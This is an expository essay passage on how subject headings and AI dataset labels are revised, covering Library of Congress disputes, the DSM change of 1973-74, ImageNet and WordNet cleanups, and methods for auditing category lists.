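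Their most convincing case is "White flight", the movement of white residents out of areas where Black people are moving in. A group of cataloguers who work on African American subjects proposed the heading in 2024. They cited as evidence a history book with the phrase in its title, two encyclopaedias and Wikipedia. The Library answered that LCSH had no pattern of headings that combined a migration with its social reason, and that starting one "particularly in this case" would conflict with its preference for neutral terms. Other cataloguers pointed out that the list already had "Amenity migration", for people who move to more attractive places, but the Library did not reply.

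This refusal is hard to reconcile with literary warrant, the principle the Library had relied on in the "massacre" dispute of 1971. Scholars use "white flight" as an ordinary term, so the same principle should have supported the proposal.

Still, a study of refused proposals can't show how often the Library decides a case on grounds of neutrality, and the Library accepts most proposals. It changed "Slaves" to "Enslaved persons" in 2023. It also accepted a heading for "White privilege" in 2022, after refusing it in 2011 and 2016.

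Public comments can affect whether a heading is changed. In late 2024 the Library listed a proposal to replace "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" with "Gender-critical feminism", on the grounds that the existing term was a slur. *LCSH, Transparency, and the Impact of Collective Action* describes the campaign against the proposal, which included an open letter and a ten-page statement on how dictionaries and published books used the two terms. More than 300 people wrote to the Library, which rejected the proposal at a meeting on 17 January 2025.

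The Library gave the number of emails demanding rejection as its reason. That was a poor reason, whichever term is better, because the other side could organise its own campaign next time. The evidence about published usage would have been a sounder basis.

### Place names changed by presidential order

Three days after that meeting, President Trump signed an executive order that renamed the Gulf of Mexico as the Gulf of America and Denali as Mount McKinley. On the morning of 18 February 2025, cataloguers learned that the Library planned 45 revisions to its headings to match the new names. Fox (2026), in *Library of Congress*, reports that comments were due the same day, although the comment period is usually three weeks. Lantrip (2025), a librarian at Pacific University, told colleagues that they could comment "through TODAY only". The Library made the changes in mid-March.

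Other proposals took much longer that year because the Library was transferring its catalogue to a new system. For example, the Library of Congress (2025) list for May included a proposal to change "African American History Month" to "Black History Month", with comments due by 23 March 2026.

On 27 August 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". The next day Berman, who was 92, typed a letter to the Library that began "DON'T DO IT". According to Fox, the Library scheduled the proposal on 3 September, announced on 4 September that it would take no comments, and approved the new heading on 11 September, eight days after scheduling it.

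In its list, the Library of Congress (2026) cited as its reason a 1947 law that created a central authority to standardize place names among federal departments. In 2025 the Library had likewise said that it deferred to the US Board on Geographic Names. Its critics answered that it had more freedom than this implied. Matthew Haugen, a Columbia University cataloguer whom Fox cites, pointed out that the Library's own instructions also tell cataloguers to consult other standard authorities. LCSH does not always follow the board either. It uses "Great Britain" where the board has "United Kingdom".

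The same instructions make the board's decision "preferred over any other name forms" outside New Zealand, so the new headings fit the Library's rules better than its critics suggest. But the rules do not explain why the Library acted so quickly. The 1947 law was in force throughout the decades in which the Library took comments, so it cannot by itself be a reason to stop taking them. Fox suspects that the Library feared retribution. After the 2025 changes, she wrote that outsiders did not know whether members of Congress had quietly given instructions or the Library's leaders had acted on their own.

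Readers can still search for the old name in catalogues that use the Library's cross-references, because the new record keeps "Ontario, Lake" as a former heading, next to older names for the lake such as "Skanadario". Books become harder to find mainly in catalogues that don't use these references. The change is more conspicuous as a statement about the lake, which the United States shares with Canada, than as an obstacle to searching.

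Library and Archives Canada, the national library, responded within two weeks. Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)"* (2026) reproduces its notice of 25 September. The library added "Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)", the exact wording that the Library of Congress had just dropped, to its separate list of Canadian Subject Headings. It told its staff to stop assigning the American heading, reasoning that the area lies largely within Canada and the catalogue should reflect Canadian usage. Other libraries can download the Canadian heading for free.

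### The psychiatrists' decision of 1973 and vote of 1974

The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM, which psychiatrists use to make diagnoses. The manual's second edition, from 1968, classed homosexuality as a sexual deviation, much as LCSH did at the time. Gay activists began disrupting the association's meetings in 1970. In 1972 John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, spoke at the annual meeting in a mask and under the name Dr. H. Anonymous because he feared for his career.

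Robert Spitzer, who sat on the association's committee on terminology, turned the dispute into a question of how to define a mental disorder. He proposed that a condition should count as one only if it regularly caused distress or went with a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were content and lived ordinary lives, so homosexuality in itself did not qualify. Earlier research supported this. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had reported that experts could not tell from personality test results which men were gay.

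On 15 December 1973, the American Psychiatric Association's trustees removed homosexuality from its list of mental disorders. They replaced it with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people who were troubled by their attraction to their own sex or wanted to change it.

Opponents, including the psychoanalyst Charles Socarides, forced a vote of the membership, arguing that the trustees had given in to political pressure. In April 1974 about 10,000 psychiatrists voted, and 58% supported the trustees.

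The question put to the members in this vote was only partly scientific. Researchers could find out whether gay people were distressed or impaired, but somebody still had to decide whether distress and impairment are what make something a disorder, which is a judgment about what the word should mean. People have mocked the vote ever since as an attempt to settle a scientific question by ballot. They are right that a 58% majority is no evidence about anybody's health, and the members would have overruled the trustees if just over a tenth of the voters had switched sides.

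The replacement diagnosis was a compromise with an obvious flaw, because the manual had no equivalent for heterosexuals who were unhappy with their orientation. The association renamed it "ego-dystonic homosexuality" in 1980 and dropped it in 1987. The World Health Organization did not vote to remove homosexuality from its International Classification of Diseases until 1990, so the two best-known lists of mental disorders differed on homosexuality for over sixteen years.

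### Drabinski's objection and the case for stable terms

Emily Drabinski's objection applies even to successful campaigns. In *Queering the Catalog* (2013), she argued that people who correct a heading assume that a right term exists and that librarians can find it. The new heading then looks as final as the old one did, although words for identity keep changing and the people they describe often disagree about them. *Classification as Colonization*, a 2025 guest post on the blog The Scholarly Kitchen, summarises her related view that catalogues disguise their bias as technical objectivity. She wanted librarians to teach readers that the catalogue is the product of choices, so that readers can question it themselves.

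The history of LCSH gives her some support. The Library replaced the heading "Cripples" with "Handicapped", and then with "People with disabilities". At each stage the catalogue presented a single approved term. The Library does keep some record of such changes. For example, the record for Lake Ontario lists the former heading and the date it changed, but few readers open these records.

Her argument is less useful to someone who has to choose a heading now. People looking for books about immigration still have to read whatever term the catalogue displays, and "Illegal aliens" is no better a heading because the alternatives are also imperfect. Teaching also reaches only readers who meet a librarian, and many people search the catalogue alone. Libraries could both correct the worst headings and show readers, on the ordinary search page, when a term changed and what it replaced.

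If no term is ever final, there is also a case for changing terms less often. John Mark Ockerbloom, who created the Dewey-like numbers that Essential AI used for its web pages, discussed the choice of headings on his blog Everybody's Libraries the day after the order about Lake Ontario. He wants headings that readers will search for, that respect the people concerned, and that other libraries also use. Shared headings let libraries exchange records, divide cataloguing work, and search one another's collections. Ockerbloom thinks these advantages usually outweigh the drawbacks of an imperfect heading.

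Ockerbloom nevertheless decided to keep "Lake Ontario" in his own catalogue of online books. Few of his readers would search for "Lake America", and he thought the name disrespectful because Trump had announced it as retaliation against Canada in a trade dispute. Ockerbloom's software can already convert between local and standard headings, so his catalogue can differ from the Library's without losing its links to other collections. Such conversion weakens the argument for everyone using the same term, at least for libraries that have someone to program it.

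### What each procedure did well and badly

The time from the first request or order to the new heading varied enormously:

| Revision | First request or order | Approval or change | Time for public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Illegal aliens" | June 2014 | November 2021 | Open from May 2016 |
| Gulf of Mexico and Denali | January 2025 | March 2025 | One day |
| Lake Ontario | 27 August 2026 | 11 September 2026 | None |

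The ordinary LCSH procedure was good at bringing out reasons but bad at reaching a decision. The Library had a real objection to "Undocumented immigrants", and answering it led the Library to the idea of naming an act instead of a person. But the procedure had no deadline, and after May 2017 the Library could leave its announced plan unfinished for more than four years without having to publish a reason. Librarians still complain that they can't find out what the Library intends. *Invitation to sign two open letters to the Library of Congress* (2026) asks for a timeline of further changes to LCSH, after the Library gave a month's notice of a change that affected many catalogues.

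Congress improved the written procedure by asking for a clear process that was open to comment. The Library followed that process closely enough in ordinary cases, but its treatment of Lake Ontario is hard to reconcile with the instruction to allow "input from stakeholders".

Deferring to the Board on Geographic Names normally gives cataloguers a quick answer, keeps the headings consistent with government maps, and saves the Library from judging every dispute over a border or river. It works badly when a president can dictate the board's answer, because the Library then has no independent check on whether anyone uses the name. A comment period might not have changed the decision, but it would have put the objections on record and given cataloguers a chance to catch mistakes.

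The psychiatrists did best at stating a general test. Spitzer's definition applied to every diagnosis in the manual, so his colleagues could debate it without arguing only about gay people. The vote let members challenge the trustees, but it left the decision to psychiatrists, and gay people outside the profession could influence it only by protest and persuasion. Removing the compromise diagnosis took another thirteen years.

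Local changes were the fastest remedy for libraries that had the resources to make them, but they left different libraries using different terms. Canada avoided much of that problem because its national library already had its own list, staff to maintain it, and a way to distribute new headings. A small American library that wants to keep "Lake Ontario" has to change the heading itself, and do so again whenever it imports a record with the new name.

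## What happened when AI datasets and WordNet were revised

Libraries keep exchanging catalogue records, so a heading that the Library of Congress changes usually reaches other catalogues eventually. AI developers tend to download a dataset once and train on their own copy, so they get later corrections only if they download the corrected version.

Between 2019 and 2025, ImageNet's makers removed categories, the makers of another dataset withdrew it, Google dropped two labels from a product, and the editors of Open English Wordnet rewrote part of the dictionary.

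### Removing categories from ImageNet, 2019 to 2021

The ImageNet team switched off downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. A user in the fast.ai forum thread *How does one "Download ImageNet"?* later quoted the site's notice that ImageNet was "under maintenance". On 17 September 2019, Yang and colleagues announced that they would remove the 1,593 person categories that their student panel had judged unsafe. By the time the cleaned dataset appeared in March 2021, the team had also removed categories that were hard to picture. Luccioni and Crawford count 2,674 removed categories, which leaves 158. The team's notice, ImageNet (2021), gives 2,702, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

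The full dataset shrank from 14,197,087 images to 13,153,500. The difference, 1,043,587, is exactly the number of images the audit had counted in the rejected categories, so the team seems to have deleted whole categories without looking for the same pictures elsewhere in the dataset. Many ImageNet pictures were in more than one category, and Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from removed categories still in the dataset under another label. Some of these other labels were harmless, such as "singer" for pictures that had also been under "songstress". But pictures from "cover girl" stayed as "G-string", and pictures from "lover" stayed as "bosom".

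The team left the categories of the 1,000-category competition subset unchanged and worked on privacy. It found 562,626 faces, in 17% of the images, and made a version with the faces blurred. *De-Facing ImageNet* reports that 24 network designs trained on the blurred images lost less than 1% accuracy on average, but almost 9% on masks and harmonicas, which are usually close to a face. According to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*, the team planned to replace the unblurred version. Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford described the blurred version as an additional option on the website, alongside the older ones.

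### Withdrawing 80 Million Tiny Images, 2020

Researchers at MIT and New York University built 80 Million Tiny Images by searching the web for WordNet nouns and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. Unlike ImageNet's makers, they did not have people screen the pictures.

Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined the labels in the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset in *Large Datasets*. The dataset had nearly 2,000 images labeled with the N-word, and VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* also lists "rape suspect" and "child molester" among its labels. Nine derogatory terms each had more than a thousand images, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*.

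Prabhu and Birhane called this inheritance the "WordNet effect" and found it in a third dataset, Tencent ML-Images. That dataset still had at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had judged unsafe, including "orphan", "bad person" and "mamma's boy". ImageNet's team had already posted the ID numbers for the unsafe categories, so other dataset makers who used WordNet could have looked them up.

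The audit also covered ImageNet's 1,000-category subset. Face-analysis programs found people in 83,436 of its pictures. This is probably a large undercount, since ImageNet's team later found faces in 17% of the subset, with human workers checking the results. After this automated count, Prabhu and Birhane searched by hand and confirmed about sixty pornographic or voyeuristic pictures, some taken up women's skirts, in five clothing categories, such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". With a reverse image search, they could identify some of the people in such categories, including teachers and professors.

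None of these labels is offensive or names a kind of person, so removing bad categories for people would not have removed the pictures.

The makers of Tiny Images took it offline at the end of June 2020, after the press reported on a preprint of the audit. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they blamed automatic collection that "relied on nouns from WordNet". They said the pictures were too small for people to inspect reliably, so the dataset would not return, and they asked other researchers to delete their copies. One of the makers, Antonio Torralba, had given The Register a different account, saying the team took the dataset offline to remove the offending images and categories.

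The makers could have deleted the slurs from the label list without looking at the pictures. That would have removed the worst labels but kept any offensive pictures filed under ordinary nouns, so the statement gives a good reason for doing more than deleting labels.

The withdrawal did not cover datasets already made from Tiny Images. One of these was CIFAR-10, which took its pictures but not its labels from the collection. Researchers were still using CIFAR-10 in 2023 and 2024, including in the experiments on merged labels and on the ranking of network designs. None of its categories is of people, so its continued use is not much of a problem for the people in the original collection.

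### Dropping "man" and "woman" from a Google service, 2020

In February 2020 Google announced that Cloud Vision, its paid service for labelling customers' pictures, would stop labelling people "man" or "woman" and use labels such as "person" instead, because appearance does not reveal a person's gender. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* connects the decision with a University of Colorado study of services from Amazon, Clarifai, Microsoft and others. The services were right more than 95% of the time for men and women who were not transgender, but misclassified trans men as women 38% of the time. They were always wrong about people with no gender identity, because "male" and "female" were the only possible answers.

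Google runs the service on its own computers, so it could change the labels without asking customers to download anything. It may not have changed the model, since replacing "woman" with "person" in the output would be enough.

A model that uses only gender-neutral labels could still treat men and women differently. An article from University College Dublin (UCD) credits Google with neutral occupation labels such as "businessperson", but also describes image-labelling programs that called adult women girls and children. "Child" is gender-neutral, so a rule against gendered labels would not stop a program from applying it to women more often than to men.

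The decision put pressure on Google's competitors. Berkman Klein Center's *Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon are under pressure to drop gender labels* (2020) quotes the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who thought Google had not gone far enough and all labels on people should be "opt-in, consensual, and revokable". Five years later, Rondina and colleagues tested Clarifai and Amazon and still found women labelled "Man" and men labelled "Woman". Some pictures had both labels, although each showed only one person. The neutral label "Person" would have been more accurate in this study because it was correct for every picture.

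### Rewriting the dictionary, 2024 and 2025

In January 2025, McCrae, Zhu and colleagues described in *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet* how they had looked for gender bias in the volunteer-run continuation of WordNet and what they had changed.

McCrae and colleagues use "structural bias" for bias in the form of words and sentences. For example, WordNet defined "policeman" as any member of a police force and "researcher" as a scientist who devotes "himself" to research. Contextual bias associates a trait or role with one gender, as in WordNet's entries for "slovenly woman" and "rich man". Definitional bias is a difference in how male and female words are defined. WordNet defined a horseman as "a man skilled in equitation", but a horsewoman only as "a woman horseman". They also counted the real people with entries in WordNet and found 2,722 men and 398 women.

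Most of the work was on the hierarchy. The old version had "police officer" and "policeman" in one synset and "policewoman" below it, which made a policewoman a kind of policeman. The editors gave "policeman" its own synset so that "police officer" could be gender-neutral. They then linked "policeman" to "man" and "policewoman" to "woman". They also separated "alumnus" and "alumna" from "graduate", and added "trophy husband" to match "trophy wife".

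The revisers added a word to WordNet only if they could find people using it, so "hodman", a labourer who carries bricks, got no female counterpart. They deleted the entry for "slovenly woman" rather than create a male version, which would only have extended the prejudice to men. They added 317 synsets and changed the definitions or links of more than 400 others.

The editors also went through 1,233 uses of "he", "she" and related pronouns in definitions. In 181 cases, a male pronoun referred to a person who could be of any gender. A female pronoun was used this way twice, once for a shopper and once for a teacher. The editors replaced most of these pronouns with the singular "they".

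The evidence that the dictionary is now fairer is uneven. The average definition of a female role grew from 8.08 words to 8.67, while the male average stayed at about 9.5. But Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of english-wordnet* lists "Lengthen overly short female definitions" among the changes, so the editors had deliberately changed what they were measuring. A longer definition is also not necessarily better, since "a female actor" is a sufficient definition of "actress". The corrected links are more convincing, because anyone can check that the dictionary no longer lists a policewoman as a kind of policeman. McCrae and colleagues did not test whether the revision changed how programs that use the dictionary behave. They also considered only gender, treated it as binary, and left other biases for later.

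The gender changes came out in the edition of 1 November 2024. Open English Wordnet's *Downloads* lists only one major change for the edition of 31 December 2025, the move of proper nouns to a separate resource, Open English Namenet. It mentions no reversal of the gender changes, so the 2025 edition presumably contains them.

McCrae and colleagues could not correct the imbalance between men and women among named people because the project had suspended adding and removing proper nouns. The standard December edition no longer has the imbalance, but only because it contains no proper nouns. A second version, 2025+, includes a selection of names and covers about as much as earlier editions, so it probably still names far more men than women.

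The revision of WordNet raised the number of role words marked as male or female from 248 to 1,186. This helps a program that has to work out which sense of a word a sentence uses, because it no longer has to match a sentence about a woman to a male entry. The same change could make an image dataset worse. If somebody used the new synsets to label photographs, a classifier would have to guess people's gender far more often, which Google had decided its service should stop doing.

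### From the dictionary to the dataset

In a downloaded copy of ImageNet, each category is a folder of pictures whose name is a number from Princeton's WordNet, such as n00004475. The folders aren't linked to any dictionary, so they don't change when volunteers correct an entry in Open English Wordnet. Princeton's original database doesn't change either.

Importing the corrections later would also require sorting old images again as well as renaming categories. If an image dataset had one folder for "police officer, policeman", its maintainers could quickly rename it "police officer", but the new category "policeman" would start out empty. To fill it, somebody would have to go through the old pictures and decide which officers were men. The Library of Congress had the same difficulty with "Juvenile delinquents".

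The pictures in the renamed folder could also remain biased. If the dataset's makers had searched for every synonym, as ImageNet's did, some pictures would have come from a search for "policeman". Most of the officers shown might then be men, even though the label was now neutral.

### From the dataset to the model

Deleting pictures from ImageNet does not change the weights of models already trained on them, because a model no longer uses its dataset once training ends. Removing the pictures' influence normally means retraining the model on the cleaned data.

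Luccioni and Crawford checked which version of ImageNet was used to train each of 65 models in a popular online collection. Only one was trained on the cleaned release. Another 24 were trained on the official 2011 version, and 38 on versions that Google or Microsoft had made from the old data. Google's version had two extra categories, "picture" and "bleacher", and Microsoft's had the labels in a different order. The other two models were trained on ImageNet-21K-P, a reduced version that leaves out categories with few pictures.

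Many of these models were older than the cleaned release, so their developers could not have used it. But 20 of the 65 came later, and 19 of those were still trained on the old categories. The survey covered one public collection, so it can't show what companies use privately.

Developers were still distributing such models in 2026. On Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, the page *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)* describes a Google model trained on 21,843 categories. The page showed 1,865,072 downloads in a month. Google had blanked the last layer, so the model can't output labels such as "kleptomaniac", and users attach a new last layer with their own labels. But Google trained the rest of the network, which users download, with the old labels.

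Microsoft's BEiT model is a clearer case, because one version still has its last layer. The example code on Hugging Face uses this version to choose one of 21,841 categories and prints the category's name. Microsoft listed this version as "generally available" in its catalogue in June 2026, seven years after ImageNet's team announced that more than half of the person categories were unsafe.

Other people then convert the weights for different software. zeromodels' *beit-large-patch16-224*, a page from August 2026, offers conversions of several BEiT models, including two with the old list of categories. LibreYOLO's *LibreViTb-cls* repackages a model trained first on the full ImageNet and then on the 1,000-category subset, and notes that the model's "learned parameters are unchanged". The model can output only those 1,000 categories. The old person labels may have left some trace in its representations,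 but neither these pages nor Luccioni and Crawford's survey measured whether those labels affect its behavior.

### Which versions people can still get

| Version | Categories | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet, 2011 | 21,841 | No longer on the official site; unofficial copies online |
| ImageNet-21K-P, made from the 2011 version | 11,221 | Shared by torrent in December 2025 |
| Full ImageNet, 2021 | 19,167 | From ImageNet on request |
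| ImageNet competition subset | 1,000 | On the website Kaggle |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | about 76,000 | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| BEiT model with the old labels | 21,841 | Free to download in 2026 |

The title of Academic Torrents' *ImageNet-21K-P dataset (processed from fall11_whole.tar)* shows that this reduced dataset came from the 2011 files. It was reduced to make training faster, not to remove bad labels. According to Hugging Face's *imagenet w21 p*, applying the same filter to the 2021 release left 10,450 categories. That is 771 fewer than in the 2011 version, so the older version probably contains several hundred person categories that ImageNet's team has rejected.

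ImageNet's official website does little to warn people that the full dataset has two versions. The *Download* page, which offers the full dataset to researchers who accept the terms, doesn't mention them. In July 2026 the latest news on the home page was still a notice from March 2021, titled "ImageNet website update". The sign-up page still advertised 21,841 synsets.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada does better by keeping a copy of the 2021 release for researchers and explaining on the same page why a dataset known as ImageNet-21k has only 19,167 categories. Luccioni and Crawford want such notices to be standard, so that anyone who downloads a dataset can see which version it is and whether its makers have replaced it.

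### What removal costs

Removing data makes new results harder to compare with old ones. If a new network design trained on the cleaned ImageNet scores half a point lower than an older design trained on the 2011 version, the cause may be the design itself or the loss of the million deleted pictures. To find out, somebody has to retrain one of the designs on the other version. Developers who want a fair comparison therefore have a reason to keep using the old data, even if they dislike some of its labels. This may be part of why so few developers switched, though Luccioni and Crawford did not ask them.

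But results were already hard to compare. Luccioni and Crawford found 25 versions of ImageNet in one popular software library, and they consider comparisons between the models in their survey unreliable because the training data differ so much. Keeping labels such as "kleptomaniac" would not have made results comparable. Training the same model designs on both versions of a dataset and publishing the difference, as the face-blurring study suggests, is a better answer.

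The loss of evidence is more serious. Luccioni and Crawford could trace 25,593 leftover pictures only because records of the 2011 version still existed. If everyone had deleted the old dataset, the cleaned one would have looked better than it was. Checking Prabhu and Birhane's findings about Tiny Images now requires a copy of the dataset, which its makers have asked people to delete.

Prabhu and Birhane wanted offensive categories removed, but they also argued that large datasets should stay open so that outsiders can audit them. Their example of a closed dataset was Google's JFT-300M, which has more than 300 million pictures. Researchers had used it in well-known papers, but outsiders could not inspect its labels. If public criticism leads only to withdrawal, companies may decide it is safer never to release a dataset.

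On the other hand, keeping everything online would be unfair to the people in the pictures. A woman photographed up her skirt gains nothing from the picture's value as evidence. But much of the evidence about labels does not require pictures. Prabhu and Birhane published a table of 75,846 categories in Tiny Images with the number of pictures in each. It lets later researchers see which slurs the dataset used as labels, and how often, without showing anyone's face.

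Changes to an online service can leave even less of a record, because customers never had a copy of the model. Barlas, Krahn and colleagues (2022), in *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, compared the labels that several services gave at different times. Gender labels had become more accurate overall, but the services still made more mistakes on pictures of Black people, and in some cases they had begun to guess more often at things like emotions. The researchers stress how hard it is to follow such changes from outside. Google introduced another labelling model in August 2024, and Google Cloud's release notes describe one changeover in which customers could use the old model for up to 180 days. After that, an auditor can study the old model only through results that someone saved.

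## How to audit and change the categories an AI system uses

An audit of an AI system's categories can start with the list of labels, which the auditor can read before running the model. The auditor then has to find out whether the data can support each label, how the list affects the model's answers, and who still uses earlier versions of the list.

### Tracing each label to its source

For each category, the auditor records the label, its source scheme and version, its definition in that version, and any changes the dataset's builders made. The version matters because editors keep revising a scheme after others have copied it. The workers who labeled ImageNet's images read definitions from Princeton WordNet, so an auditor who looks up "policeman" in the revised Open English Wordnet checks a definition the workers never saw.

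Some of this information may be in a datasheet, where a dataset's makers explain why and how they made the dataset, what it contains and which uses they recommend. Ciston advises asking where data came from at every stage of a project. The auditor should also ask why the builders chose the source scheme. If they chose it mainly because it was available and official, as the Brazilian team did with its government vocabulary, nobody may have checked whether it suits the data.

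When the records are missing, the number of categories can suggest which list a model was trained on. A model with 21,841 ImageNet categories was almost certainly trained on the 2011 list, because the 2021 list has 19,167.

Comparing an old version of a source scheme with a newer one shows which terms its editors have dropped. Grabus, Logan and Greenberg (2022), in *Temporal Concept Drift and Alignment*, did this with the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH). They had a program choose up to ten subject terms for each of 90 entries from editions of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* published between 1788 and 1911, once from the 1910 headings and once from a simplified 2020 version. Of the 1,478 results from the 1910 list, 107 (7.24%) were terms that the 2020 list no longer had in the same form.

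Among the replacements, "Gipsies" had become "Romanies" and "Mohammedans" had become "Muslims", but "Polyzoa", a group of small water animals, had also become "Bryozoa". The percentage counts all of these equally, so it measures changes in wording, not the removal of value judgments. It also misses terms whose definition or position changed while the wording stayed the same. A term may also survive because nobody has yet managed to change it. For example, a comparison of the 1993 and 2020 headings would have shown "Illegal aliens" as unchanged. An auditor can use the method to decide which labels to read first, but a low percentage doesn't justify skipping the rest.

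### Reviewing the list with the people it describes

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, offer a useful checklist. They studied image tagging, in which a program attaches descriptive words to pictures. A biased lending program can deprive people of a loan, but a tagging program mostly affects how people see a social group and its standing in society. The researchers distinguish four harms of this kind. Most of the examples in the table are theirs:

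| Harm | Meaning | What to look for in the list | What to look for in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treating a social group as natural and fixed | Labels for race or gender | A gender label that changes with a person's hair |
| Stereotyping | Applying an overgeneralised belief about a group | "Girly" or "boyish" | "Nurse" on pictures of female doctors |
| Demeaning | Suggesting that a group deserves less respect | Slurs | "Costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes |
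| Erasing | Failing to recognise a group or things important to it | "Bible" but no "Quran" or "Torah" | No "person" label for people wearing hijabs |

"Costume" is a harmless word, so someone who read only the list would probably approve it. Accurate labels can also do harm. If a program describes men by their jobs and women by their looks, each label may be correct, but together they suggest that looks are what matters about women. Katzman and colleagues also give the example of a photograph of suffragists marching, tagged "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are accurate but leave out why the women were marching.

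The auditor should show the people whom the labels describe each label's name, definition and parent category, along with a sample of the pictures or texts that received it. ImageNet's student reviewers saw only the names and definitions. Before showing the list, the auditor should ask these people which categories they expect to find, because people who have already read a list are less likely to notice what is missing from it.

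Software can help choose material for the panel but can't replace the panel. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, trained models to flag gender-biased language in a Scottish archive's catalogue, then held a workshop with library and heritage staff. The models could broaden the staff's understanding of bias but could not find it reliably, because it depends so much on context. For example, one catalogue entry describes Dr. Susan Binnie Anderson as "a young married woman with two small children" who found it difficult to keep her medical career going. The entry contains no insulting words, but some readers will see an assumption that mothers can't be doctors, while others will see a fair account of what women faced at the time.

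Havens and colleagues also found that a remedy for bias can favour one community while harming another. The auditor should therefore record who disagreed and why, instead of reporting only the panel's average.

### Checking whether the data can show the label

For each label, the auditor asks what evidence would show whether it applies and whether the model receives that evidence. A photograph can show that someone is holding a trumpet but not that two people are sisters, which a birth certificate could show. For gender or religion, the best evidence is usually the person's own account, which a program that sorts people by appearance doesn't use. Katzman and colleagues regard this as a separate harm to the individual, because it denies people the chance to identify themselves.

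Where independent evidence exists, the auditor can test the label against it. To test "sister", they would collect pictures of pairs of women known to be sisters and pairs known not to be, matched for age and setting, and see whether the model can tell them apart. Comparing the model with people who have seen only the same photographs is not enough, since those people may be guessing from the same misleading clues. ImageNet's category "ancient", for people of the ancient world, had high accuracy because the model could recognise old objects. If nobody can say what would count as independent evidence for a label, as with "snob", it should not be on the list.

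### What kappa measures

Dataset builders often judge labels by how well annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 portraits into "snob" and "not a snob", and each labels half of them "snob". By chance, they would both choose "snob" for a quarter of the portraits and "not a snob" for another quarter, so *P*ₑ is 0.5. If they agree on 90 portraits, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

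Most researchers would consider 0.8 a good agreement score between two annotators. It means that they apply the label "snob" consistently, which they could do by giving it to everyone with a raised chin. The score doesn't establish whether the people in the portraits are snobs or whether the category should exist.

*Essential-Web v1.0*, the collection of web pages with Dewey-like numbers, used a variant of kappa because each page could have two labels per category. Under this variant, two annotations agree if they share at least one label. If one model labels a page "medicine" and "history" and another labels it "history" and "religion", that counts as full agreement. The formula makes some allowance for this, since *P*ₑ takes into account how often each model gives two labels, but the score does not show that the models disagreed about medicine.

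The researchers compared the large model that supplied the training labels with two other language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a random sample of 2,017 pages. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 for the ten main subject classes, 0.81 for the second level, 0.64 for the third, and only 0.52 for whether a page was technically correct. The researchers take a high kappa as a sign that the labels have clear definitions. That may be right, but models trained on similar text can also agree because they share habits, including mistakes.

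The falling scores also show that choosing a scheme by its kappa is risky, because annotators agree more easily on broad categories. If a list has only "Christianity" and "other religions", annotators will agree almost perfectly on how to label a page on Buddhism. Dividing "other religions" into several labels would probably lower the score, even if it made the list fairer.

### Overlap and recall

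Normalized mutual information, or NMI, measures how much a page's label in one category tells you about its label in another. For two sets of labels *X* and *Y*, the makers of *Essential-Web v1.0* divide the information that the sets share, *I*, by the average of their entropies:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I}{\left(H_X + H_Y\right)/2}, \qquad I = H_X + H_Y - H_{XY}$$

Entropy, *H*, measures how unpredictable a set of labels is. It equals −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of pages with each label. The last term is the entropy of the pairs, counting each combination of two labels as one label. An NMI of 0 means the two sets are independent, and 1 means either label determines the other. The makers wanted low values, so that each category would add new information. For the large model, the average NMI over pairs of categories was 0.079 on the random sample, after the makers left out some categories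 that overlapped by design.

A low NMI does not show that a category is worth having. If someone tossed a coin for every page and recorded the result as a thirteenth category, its NMI with the others would be close to 0, the best possible score.

NMI can also be fairly low when a stereotype is strong. Suppose a set of 100 pictures has 50 labelled "nurse" and 50 labelled "doctor", and 40 of the nurses are women and 40 of the doctors are men. Someone who guessed the job from the gender would be right 80% of the time, but the NMI between job and gender is only 0.28.

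The makers also measured recall, the share of relevant pages that receive the right label. They chose 42 web addresses known for mathematics, with 16,199 pages in their sample. The label "mathematics" covered 98.0% of those pages but only 0.5% of the whole sample. This is good evidence that the label works for sites people already recognise as mathematical. An auditor could adapt the test by choosing sites written by a particular group, such as disabled people, and checking which labels their pages receive. If most are labelled "medicine", the scheme probably treats disability as an illness even when the pages are about work or housing.

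### Changing the list and running the model again

Katzman and colleagues sort existing tests into five types. Researchers can look for labels they already consider bad, compare how often different groups receive each label, compare accuracy between groups, alter a picture to see whether the labels change, or examine the model's internal representations. The most direct way to find out what the list of labels does is to change it and keep everything else the same. None of these tests does that, but the CLIP researchers did when they added "child" to their labels.

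If a model reads its labels as text, the auditor can run the same inputs with the old list and the new one and count how many inputs get a different label. With a standard classifier, the auditor can remove a label by taking the label with the next-best score, or merge two by adding their probabilities, but adding a category requires retraining, which changes the model as well as the list.

Suppose a city uses a language model to sort residents' letters into "housing", "roads" and "crime", and then adds "disability access". The numbers are invented:

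| Letters from | Number | Label changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled residents | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Other residents | 900 | 15 | 1.7% |
| All residents | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

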